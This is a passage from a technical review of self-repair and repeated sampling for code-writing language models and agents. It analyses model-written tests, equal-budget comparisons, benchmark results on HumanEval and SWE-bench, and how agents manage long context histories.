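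The self-critique formula can take these errors into account. As before, a is the share of programs that are correct at first. Let m be the share of correct programs that fail the tests, and d the chance that the model then spoils such a program. Let q be the share of wrong programs that pass, and r the chance that the model repairs a wrong program when the tests do catch it. After one round,

$$a' = a(1-md) + (1-a)(1-q)r$$

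Incorrect tests raise m, and tests that cover too few cases raise q. A complete suite has neither fault, so m and q are zero and the model breaks no correct programs.

GPT-4o's results show how much m matters for a strong model. It initially solved 151 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and about 67 of its test suites contained an error. Even if all 13 wrong programs had faulty suites, about 54 correct programs would still have been run against a wrong test. Spoiling more than a quarter of those 54 would outweigh repairing all 13 failures. GPT-4o lost a net five problems in the first round, so it must have ignored most of the wrong tests.

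`can_arrange` was one of the programs it broke. GPT-4o's first version was correct, but the model had also written a test that expected 1 where the specification required 4. When the program failed this test, the model reinterpreted the task to match the test and submitted a wrong program. The repair round followed the same steps as the example at the start of this section, except that the test's expected value was wrong.

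Giving the model less feedback was often safer. When the scaffold reported only that the program had failed, GPT-4o lost one problem in the first round instead of five. Incorrect details about a failure seem to do more harm than an incorrect report that the program failed.

On 450 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o initially scored 46.0%, so a failed test was much more likely to indicate a real bug. Two rounds of repair using its own tests raised its score to 49.1% when it was told only that the program had failed, and to 48.0% when it was also given details of the failure. The other three models did not improve on these problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when given the details.

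Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected output. The scaffold ran the program on the model's test inputs and showed the model how the variables changed from one block of code to the next. The model then had to decide whether the program was right. With this method, GPT-4o kept its correct version of `can_arrange`. After two rounds, GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench score had risen to 47.6% and Claude's to 56.4%. Both gains were small, but Claude had lost 6.5 points when it saw full details from its own tests. A model is less likely to misread what its program did than to be misled by a wrong prediction of what the program should do.

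### Voyager: judging success from the state of a game

GPT-4 had already worked from this kind of evidence in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program that controls the character. The scaffold runs the program and returns any code errors and messages from the game, such as that the character needs seven more iron ingots. In place of tests, a second copy of GPT-4 reads the task and the character's state, including its inventory, decides whether the task is complete, and suggests what to do if it isn't. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

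The full system found 63 different items within 160 calls for new code. Removing the verifier, a second GPT-4, cut the number of items by 73%, which would leave about 17, and no other kind of feedback mattered as much. The verifier had outside evidence, so its success doesn't show that GPT-4 can judge its own work unaided, which it did badly with graph colourings. To see whether the character has a stone shovel, for example, the verifier only has to read a list of possessions supplied by the game. It still made occasional mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

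The verifier also determines whether the agent keeps a program and starts the next task or tries again, a role that Wang and colleagues stress. The ablation therefore removed both the criticism and the agent's check that it had finished a task. This makes the 73% drop good evidence that an agent needs a reliable signal of success, but weaker evidence that GPT-4's advice was useful.

### Tests that coding agents write

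Agents that repair real software can choose whether to write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models, all using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

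Different models vary in many other ways, so the team also changed the instructions for four of the models and ran them again:

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
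| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved issues is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it newly solved 27 issues and newly failed 27 others, so random variation could easily obscure a modest effect. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Solving 13 fewer issues may be acceptable in some settings if it halves the input, but the experiment doesn't show that Kimi's tests were useless.

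It also does not show that agents can do without execution feedback, because the team counted only Python files whose names mark them as tests. An agent without such files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code in the shell.

The contents of the files suggest that agents often use "tests" to see what a program does rather than to check it. All five models that wrote enough tests included more statements that print values than assertions that check them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 prints and 5 assertions for the issues it solved. A print shows what the program did without requiring the model to predict the answer, so it avoids the error that spoiled `can_arrange`. More than half of the assertions checked for one exact value, and this kind is the most prone to that error.

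Two other systems from 2026 use model-written tests for more specific purposes and report better results. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several tests that reproduce the bug from different angles, then runs them to diagnose the cause before writing a repair. Tested with five models, it solved an average of 59.4% of issues on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified. This was 8.0 to 8.9 points more than the agents it was compared with. That comparison covers the whole system, but Guo and colleagues report that both the varied tests and the diagnosis contributed substantially. *REAgent* (2026) counts a reproduction test as correct only if it fails on the original code and passes with the developers' fix. A considerable share of its tests did not meet this standard, but it also reports that imperfect tests can substantially improve repair.

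These results are compatible with the losses on HumanEval. GPT-4o began there with 92% of its programs correct, so there were many correct programs that a wrong test could lead it to break. An agent starting on a reported bug knows that the existing code is faulty, and it can check that a new test fails before changing anything. Agentless used the same check, but fewer than half of the tests that failed on the original code then passed on the developers' fix. Reproducing a failure is easier than specifying the correct behaviour, and an agent that relies solely on its own test can still reject a good repair.

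## Repair compared with repeated sampling at equal cost

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng reported in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (March 2024) that GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of HumanEval in a single pass and GPT-4 solved 67.0%, while GPT-3.5 in an agent loop reached "up to 95.1%". People still cite these figures in favour of agents. In them, the loop raised GPT-3.5's score much more than switching to GPT-4 did, but a loop writes several programs for each problem, and GPT-3.5 might have gained as much by writing each one from scratch.

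### Where the 95.1% came from

In the text, Ng doesn't name the system behind the last figure. The most likely candidate is LDB, a debugging scaffold. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) had reported exactly 95.1% for LDB a month earlier. LDB runs a failed program on one of the example tests in the task description and records the value of every variable after each block of code. The model checks each block against the task, then rewrites the program. This repeats for up to ten rounds, or until the program passes all the example tests. The final program is scored on hidden tests.

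In that experiment, GPT-3.5 debugged programs written by Reflexion, the GPT-4 system that writes its own tests, and 91.5% of those programs were already correct. When GPT-3.5 used LDB to debug its own programs, its score rose from 73.8% to 82.9%.

So the 47 points between Ng's two figures for GPT-3.5 have at least three sources. Nearly 26 points separate his single-pass score from the one Zhong and colleagues measured with their version of the model and their prompt. About 9 came from LDB, and the other 12 from starting with GPT-4's programs. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) also did not reproduce the top score in five runs of the same combination, which averaged 88.9% and reached 91.5% at best.

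### Counting the attempts

A repair loop that writes k programs shows a benefit from feedback only if its success rate exceeds pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of issues, compared with 2.67% for the model in a single pass, but at about 13 times the cost. If every issue had a 2.67% chance of success on each pass, 13 passes would solve 1 − 0.9733^13, or about 30%, well above the agent's score.

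That is the highest value consistent with the single-pass average, because issues differ in difficulty. The 2.67% is eight issues out of 300, and if the model always solved those eight and never any others, 13 passes would still solve 2.67%. The real figure is probably nearer the bottom of this range, since the file search gave the model the same files every time, and more attempts don't help if the faulty file isn't among them. Finding the real figure requires drawing the samples, and a selection method must then pick the working program out of the 13.

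Repairs also cost more than fresh attempts because the prompt includes the failed program and the error. Suppose a repair costs twice as much as a new attempt, and a new attempt succeeds 20% of the time. At least one of two independent new attempts would succeed 36% of the time, so a repair would have to succeed more often than that to be the better choice.

Zhong and colleagues compared LDB with repeated sampling by GPT-3.5 over ten rounds. Repeated sampling and the older Self-Debug method improved little after two or three rounds, while LDB continued to gain. This suggests that detailed information about a program's execution can help where a new attempt doesn't. However, they compared the methods by number of rounds, and an LDB round is expensive. When Kapoor and colleagues ran LDB with GPT-3.5 on all of HumanEval, it cost $0.63, about 12 times as much as having the model attempt each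 problem once.

### Repair trees

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, built the equal-budget baseline into their experiment. They describe repair as a tree that starts from the task. The model writes n_p drafts, and the scaffold runs each one on the tests. For every failed draft, the model then writes n_fr repaired programs, each with its own explanation of the error. The tree contains at most

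$$k = n_p + n_p\,n_{fr}$$

programs, so the fair comparison is with pass@k for independent drafts.

The team tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a set of Python problems that range from introductory exercises to competition tasks. Ten drafts with one repair each produce up to 20 programs, and their pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. Two drafts with ten repairs each produce up to 22 programs, and their pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent drafts. If independent drafts had a pass rate of 60% in both cases, the first arrangement would score 63% and the second about 58%.

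GPT-4's best setup beat the baseline by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS as a whole, although it beat its baseline by up to 34% on the competition problems. On HumanEval, Code Llama, a small open model, gained at most 10%, and GPT-3.5 gained at most 3%.

For every model, repair became more worthwhile as the number of drafts grew, but making more repairs to each draft rarely justified the extra compute. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close to correct. If a draft uses the wrong algorithm, ten small repairs will probably all keep it. They also found it hard to predict when repair would outperform fresh attempts, because both succeed more often on easier problems.

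The scaffold had the full test suite, so the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to grade them. The budget counts programs but not the tokens spent on explanations. This favours repair, but the overall pattern was the same when the team counted tokens.

The explanations seem to be the weak step. Sixteen programmers explained the errors in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, with two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each of these explanations and 25 from each of its own. The table shows the share of repairs that passed.

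| Explanation by | Introductory | Interview level | Competition | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Programmers | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. GPT-4 never said it was unsure, as the programmers sometimes did. Only two of the human explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying finished repairs from them.

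The experiment shows that GPT-4 could fix many bugs that it could not diagnose. Having programmers explain the bugs isn't a cheaper way to solve problems, though, because their time costs far more than a few extra samples. A better model's explanations had a similar effect. GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's explanations than with its own, and better than the equal-budget baseline, at every budget tested. The content of the criticism clearly matters for programs, provided that it is accurate, although it hardly mattered for graph colouring.

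### Simple retries on HumanEval

Kapoor and colleagues compared published agents with three methods that take only a few lines of code. All three run the model's program on the example tests in the task description and ask the model for a new program if it fails. The new prompt contains neither the failed program nor the error.

"Retry" calls GPT-4 Turbo up to five times with the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the output, at zero. This can still work because the model's answers vary slightly even at zero. "Warming" raises the temperature in steps to 0.5 to make later attempts more varied. "Escalation" starts with the small Llama 3 8B, then moves to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, each only if the cheaper model's program fails. The results are averages over five runs, and the cost is the total for all 164 problems.

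| Method | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo, single pass | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 Turbo | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 Turbo | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming did as well as LDB for less than half the cost. Reflexion and LATS, an agent that explores several versions of a program at once, did slightly worse than a single pass, perhaps because both rely partly on tests that the model writes. Results were similar with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 86.5% in a single pass, 90.6% with warming and 80.2% with Reflexion.

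Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody had yet shown that reflection or debugging caused the gains credited to them. The conclusion is fair for HumanEval, but GPT-4 Turbo failed only about 17 of its problems in a single pass, and warming solved about six of those, which leaves little room for any method to stand out. They accept that more elaborate methods may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. The simple methods also depend on running the code. Their results are evidence that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to read its errors on these problems, but it still needed tests to determine when to stop.

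### How far more samples go

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They distinguish coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from precision, the ability to identify that sample. For programs, coverage is the same as pass@k.

The SWE-bench Lite experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an inexpensive open model, inside the Moatless Tools scaffold. Each sample was a complete agent run, so the experiment repeated the whole loop instead of replacing it. One run solved 15.9% of issues, five solved 29.6%, and 250 solved 56%. If all issues had been equally hard, five runs would be expected to solve 58%.

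*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses these runs, leaving out 34 issues whose tests don't always give the same result for the same change. The share of issues still unsolved after k runs falls roughly as

$$1-\text{pass@}k \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

with α about 0.12. Halving the unsolved share therefore takes 2^(1/0.12), or more than 300, times as many runs. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, α is 0.34, and about eight times as many attempts are enough. Repeated sampling is a cheap way to improve results on short exercises and soon becomes an expensive one on real software.

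Repeated sampling can still cost less than using a better model. Five runs of the DeepSeek model on every issue cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues. With the same scaffold, a single run of GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and a single run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. Repeated sampling does not work for every model, however. The older Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

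The DeepSeek figures assume that a perfect judge picks the right run. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's hidden tests as the judge, which a developer with a new bug doesn't have. They compare their 56% with the 43% of the best system at the time, which had to submit one change without seeing the hidden tests. Agentless gives a more realistic idea of the difference between producing a correct patch and selecting it. It produced a correct patch for 42% of the issues but submitted one for only 32%.

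Without any tests, the gap can be much larger. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3 8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select an answer by majority vote or with a separate model trained to score answers. The best of these methods chose the right answer for only 40.5% of problems with 100 samples and 41.4% with 10,000.

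### When wrong programs pass the tests

Most tests fall between a perfect judge and no judge. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, correct programs always pass the tests, and a wrong program passes with probability q. The scaffold draws up to k programs and submits the first one that passes. The chance that it submits a correct program is

$$A_k=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}\left[1-\big((1-p)(1-q)\big)^k\right]$$

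The part in brackets is the chance that at least one program passes, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The fraction in front is the chance that a passing program is correct, and it doesn't depend on k. More attempts therefore make it less likely that nothing passes, but they don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct.

If a weak model is right 10% of the time and its tests let through 5% of wrong programs, ten attempts raise its accuracy to about 55%, but further attempts can't raise it above 69%. A model that is right 75% of the time in a single attempt therefore beats it, however many samples the weak model draws.

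Real sets of problems are less favourable than this because they include some the model cannot solve. On those, each new attempt is only another chance for a wrong program to be accepted. With q at 5%, the scaffold submits a wrong program 40% of the time after ten attempts and 99% after 100. If a wrong program does more damage than an admission of failure, the scaffold should stop early.

Kapoor and colleagues saw this effect in their escalation method, which scored below GPT-4 Turbo partly because some programs from the cheaper models passed the example tests and then failed the hidden ones, so the scaffold never called the better model. Weak tests can do even more harm. If they were as unreliable as the ones GPT-4 wrote for Reflexion on MBPP, a scaffold could not get much above 84% with either repairs or fresh attempts, because both stop at the first program that passes.

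### Comparisons from 2026

Newer models may make better use of error messages. Arimbur compared one draft and up to four repairs with five independent samples on HumanEval:

| Model | Repair | Tokens | Five samples | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
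| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Fresh samples worked better for the smallest model, and repair did at least as well for the other three. Arimbur concludes that error messages become more valuable as models improve. That may be right, but the largest difference in the table is only six problems. The repairs also ran at temperature 0 and the samples at 0.8, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of temperature.

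Repair used fewer tokens with all four models, but this result probably depends on when each method stopped. The repair loop ended as soon as a program passed. Arimbur's counts of problems solved in each round imply that Llama 3.3 70B wrote 236 programs during repair. Five samples for every problem make 820 programs, and the token count suggests that the scaffold drew all of them even when the first had passed. Sampling used 231,000 tokens, or about 280 per program, while repair used 112,000, or about 475 per program. If sampling had also stopped at the first success, after about as many programs as repair, it would have used roughly 66,000 tokens.

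Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue for revision on different grounds in *Refining Over Resampling*. They worked on maths problems, without tests, and found that additional samples mostly repeat earlier ones. On a set of competition problems, 2 samples contained about 1.2 distinct lines of reasoning on average, and 32 contained only about 2.5. Their method puts each of eight solutions through four rounds in which the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A majority vote then decides the answer.

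With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems to 58.0%, from 29.4% with a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model trained for mathematics, improved only from 79.0% to 81.6%. But the method calls the model 104 times per problem, while the majority vote calls it eight times. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of initial samples but not the computation.

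A plain vote over 104 samples might not have closed the gap for the smaller model, because Brown and colleagues found that voting improves very little beyond 100 samples. The experiment is still weak evidence for self-critique. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique but kept the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.6%, so the critique added only 2.4 points.

### Searching a tree of programs

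A scaffold can combine repair and fresh attempts through tree search. It keeps every program written so far, along with its test results, and after each new result it uses the next model call either to repair a promising program or to start again with another approach. An ordinary repair loop, which always repairs the latest program, and repeated sampling, which always starts again, are special cases of this search.

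This should suit Olausson and colleagues' finding that several different drafts with a few repairs work better than many repairs of one draft. It is hard to tell which program is promising, though. Programs are usually judged by the number of tests they pass, which can mislead. For `can_arrange`, the function that finds the last drop in a list, a program that always returns −1 passes every test on a list without a drop. A program with the right logic but a misspelled variable name may crash on every test, even though it needs only a one-word repair.

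One way to allow for such mistakes is to leave part of the choice to chance. Arimbur describes REx, a method by Tang and colleagues that uses Thompson sampling to choose between repairing and resampling. Thompson sampling keeps an estimate of each option's chance of success and of how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a random value from each estimate and takes the option with the highest one. Applied to programs, this favours those that look promising, but repeated failures lower a program's estimate and make the others more likely to be chosen.

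Searching more widely also costs more. Kapoor and colleagues ran LATS, a tree search, for up to eight iterations with three alternatives at each step. With GPT-4 Turbo, it cost about 70 times as much as a single pass and solved no more problems. GPT-3.5 had more room to improve, and LATS raised its score from 73.9% to 80.4% for $9.49. LDB reached 80.2% with the same model for $0.63. Escalation, which uses GPT-4 Turbo only for problems that cheaper models fail, solved 85.0% for $0.27.

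## Long context and memory

A repair takes more computation than a fresh attempt because the failed program goes back into the prompt. An agent has this kind of overhead at every step. The model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the instructions and everything that has happened so far, including files the model has already read and commands that failed. The 2023 proposal relied on longer context windows to make room for this record. Longer windows let an agent run for more steps, but the computation required grows quickly, and models don't use a long text as well as a short one.

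### The arithmetic of a 50-step session

If the instructions and the task take up P tokens and each step adds s more, the prompt at step t contains P + (t − 1)s tokens. Over n steps, the scaffold sends the model a total of

$$T = nP + s\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

This example uses P = 3,000 and s = 1,500. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that command output makes up around 84% of an average SWE-agent turn. At that share, it would account for about 1,260 of the 1,500 tokens, and the model's thought and command would account for the other 240.

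By step 50, the prompt has grown to 76,500 tokens, a realistic size for some agents. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 77,700 tokens per run on SWE-bench Verified for CodeAct, an agent from the open-source OpenHands project. Over the whole session, the scaffold sends 1,987,500 tokens, so it sends each token about 26 times on average. At GPT-4's launch price of $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens, this would cost about $60. Doubling the session to 100 steps would almost quadruple the total, to 7.7 million tokens.

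| Context window | Last step that fits | Tokens sent by then |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 4 | 21,000 |
| 128,000 | 84 | 5.5 million |
| 1 million | 665 | 333 million |

An agent with the original GPT-4's window of about 8,000 tokens would run out of room at step 5. At step 50, the window would hold only three of the previous 49 steps, which explains why AutoGPT's prompt told the model to save important information to files immediately. GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens holds the whole session. A window of 1 million tokens holds about eight times as many steps as GPT-4 Turbo's, but filling it one step at a time means processing about 61 times as many tokens in total.

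Many providers lower this cost by caching. They store the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge less to reuse it. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-step session would cost about $8 instead of $60. But caching doesn't shorten the text the model must process, and a scaffold that edits an early step loses the stored computation for everything after it.

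### How much of the window a model can use

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lost in the Middle* that a model may not use a fact even when it is in the context window. They gave models a question with up to 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position.

Given 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 63.2% when it came last, and 53.8% when it came tenth. It scored 56.1% with no passages, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth. GPT-4 scored higher, but its accuracy also dipped when the answer was in the middle. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a context window four times as large did no better on prompts that fitted both versions.

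Newer models handle 3,000 tokens easily, so recent tests use much longer prompts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Its score is an average over all lengths up to a set limit, with longer lengths weighted more heavily. Raising the limit from 128,000 to 1 million tokens lowered scores by an average of 24.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first at the lower limit and Claude Opus 4.6 at the higher one. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5%, while that of GLM-4.7 without reasoning fell by 60.5%.

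The size of the loss also depended on the task. Gemini's score for retrieving facts fell from 85.0 to 49.7, but its score for learning from examples in the prompt stayed at 98.3. Many models lost less on understanding code than on retrieval, which is encouraging for coding agents, although finding one important line in a long record of old commands is closer to retrieval. Some of the losses occurred because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of any prompt that exceeded a model's context window.

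Performance can drop well before 1 million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and the median model scored 10.4 percentage points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points and more often invented answers about things the documents never mentioned, while one model lost nothing. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on many tasks with 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A single "effective context length" for a model is therefore misleading, because the length it can handle depends on the task.

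### Old output in SWE-agent

More history can make an agent perform worse even when it fits in the context window. In SWE-agent's standard version, which shortens all but the latest five outputs to a single line each, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues. When Yang and colleagues kept the full history, it solved 15.0%, or nine fewer issues. It solved only 12.7% when shown whole files instead of 100-line windows.

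Old output may mislead the model. If the model reads a file at step 4 and edits it at step 8, the full history contains both the outdated and the current code. A longer history also makes each step more expensive, so an agent with a $4 limit can take fewer steps. The ablation didn't separate these two effects, so it can't show how much each contributed to the three-point loss.

### When the history contains the model's own mistakes

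Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a more specific problem that arises when the history is long. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If `apple` is 12 and `river` is −5, the correct totals after those two words are 12 and then 7. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so failures are errors in carrying out the steps.

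If a model gets each turn right with constant probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the length it can complete half the time is

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If accuracy per turn stays constant, a model that is 99% accurate has a 50% chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 turns, so a small improvement per turn allows much longer tasks. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy per turn fell as the session went on. It was almost perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

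To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so length alone was not a problem for them, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. One possible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and after a series of wrong answers another wrong answer is plausible.

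Qwen3's reasoning mode removed the effect, and its accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model toward correct results rather than likely continuations. The prompt also left out the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each answer afresh. Deleting old history also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

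Repairing software involves far more than adding numbers, and an agent can often correct an earlier mistake. Still, the effect may partly explain why earlier agents repeated themselves, as in the SWE-agent run where GPT-4 Turbo kept scrolling through a file.

A shorter history isn't always better, though. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of steps in decision-making tasks and compared an ordinary history with a compressed one and one padded with extra text. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the ordinary history, 0.67 with padding and 0.50 with compression. Padding lowered success overall but did not make it fall faster, which suggests that the number of dependent steps caused the decline. Success fell fastest with compression, probably because later steps needed details that compression had removed.

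### Dropping or summarising old steps

SWE-agent uses the simplest remedy, often called observation masking, which shortens old output but keeps every thought and command. If the model needs the output again, it has to repeat the command.

Summarising takes an extra call to a model. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the scaffold waits until 31 turns have accumulated, then sends the oldest 21 to a model to summarise. It replaces those turns with the summary and leaves the latest ten unchanged. After another 21 turns, it summarises again, including the previous summary in the text to condense. Anything the first summary leaves out is therefore missing from all later ones.

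They compared both methods with keeping the full history on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, allowing up to 250 turns per run. Masking kept the latest ten outputs. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
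| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups. This is about the saving expected from the 50-step example, where keeping only the latest ten outputs would cut the total from 1.99 million tokens to about 1.0 million. Summaries usually saved a similar amount, but agents using them did not clearly solve more issues than agents using masking in any set-up.

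The only statistically significant changes in the number of issues solved were decreases. With reasoning enabled, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 20 fewer issues when using masking and 45 fewer when using summaries. GPT-4 Turbo's three-point gain from a shorter history therefore does not hold for every model, so a scaffold designer has to test each one.

Summaries have a clearer advantage in very long runs. Masking slows the prompt's growth but doesn't stop it, because the thoughts and commands remain. With the same figures as before, a masked prompt would reach about 75,000 tokens by step 250. A scaffold that summarises every 21 turns would keep it below about 50,000, however long the run, as long as the summary stayed short. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that combining the two methods cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

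An agent that condenses its history on a fixed schedule may do so at a bad moment, such as halfway through tracing a bug. *Context as a Tool* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made summarising a command that the agent can issue when it finishes a stage of work. The prompt contains the task, a condensed record of earlier stages and the recent steps in full. A model trained to use this command solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified and did significantly better than ReAct-style agents and fixed-schedule compression. That result reflects the combined effect of the command and the training.

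### Notes, retrieval and helper agents

An agent can also keep information outside the prompt. Suppose it discovers at step 6 that the tests run only with a particular configuration value set. It writes this to a notes file, and the scaffold later removes step 6 from the history. When the tests fail for no obvious reason at step 40, the agent can read the file instead of rediscovering the cause. This works only if the model recognises at step 6 that the fact will matter, remembers at step 40 that the file exists, and corrects the notes when they go out of date.

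An agent can use the program it is repairing as memory, because its edits stay on disk after the scaffold deletes the steps that made them from the context, and it can reread any file. This may explain why masking did so little damage on SWE-bench. Compression did more damage in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, perhaps because the agents there could not recover lost details as easily.

When the notes or the code are too long to read in full, the scaffold can use retrieval, which searches the stored text for passages related to the current problem and puts only the best matches into the prompt. A relevant passage that the search misses never reaches the model, as sometimes happened with Agentless. Fetching more passages helps only partly. Liu and colleagues found that giving GPT-3.5 Turbo 50 passages instead of 20 improved its accuracy by only about 1.5%, although the larger set was more likely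 to contain the answer.

A helper agent works in a separate context. The main agent gives it a limited job, such as finding where a program reads its settings. The helper runs its own loop and returns a short report, which is all the scaffold adds to the main history. At 1,500 tokens per step, a 20-step search would add 30,000 tokens to the main agent's prompt if it did the search itself, compared with 500 for a short report from a helper. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a related design called Context-Folding, in which one agent branches off to do a subtask and then replaces the record of that branch with a summary.

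This removes failed searches and dead ends from the main context, which should also help with the problem Sinha and colleagues identified. But the helper has only the information the main agent passes to it, and the main agent can't see the evidence behind the helper's report. If the helper names the wrong file, the main agent may edit that file for many steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* notes that, late in a long run, most current agents struggle to detect and undo an early mistake.

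Some researchers now use small contexts by choice. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that works through long documents in a scaffold that limits each agent to 8,000 tokens of context, about the same as the original GPT-4 had. The comparison model, GPT-5.4, has a 1-million-token limit and reads the whole document in one call.

### The whole repository in one prompt

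Jiang and colleagues took the opposite approach. An agent explores a project because it can't see all the files at once, but on SWE-bench every file is available from the start. A model that can read the whole project together may not need to explore.

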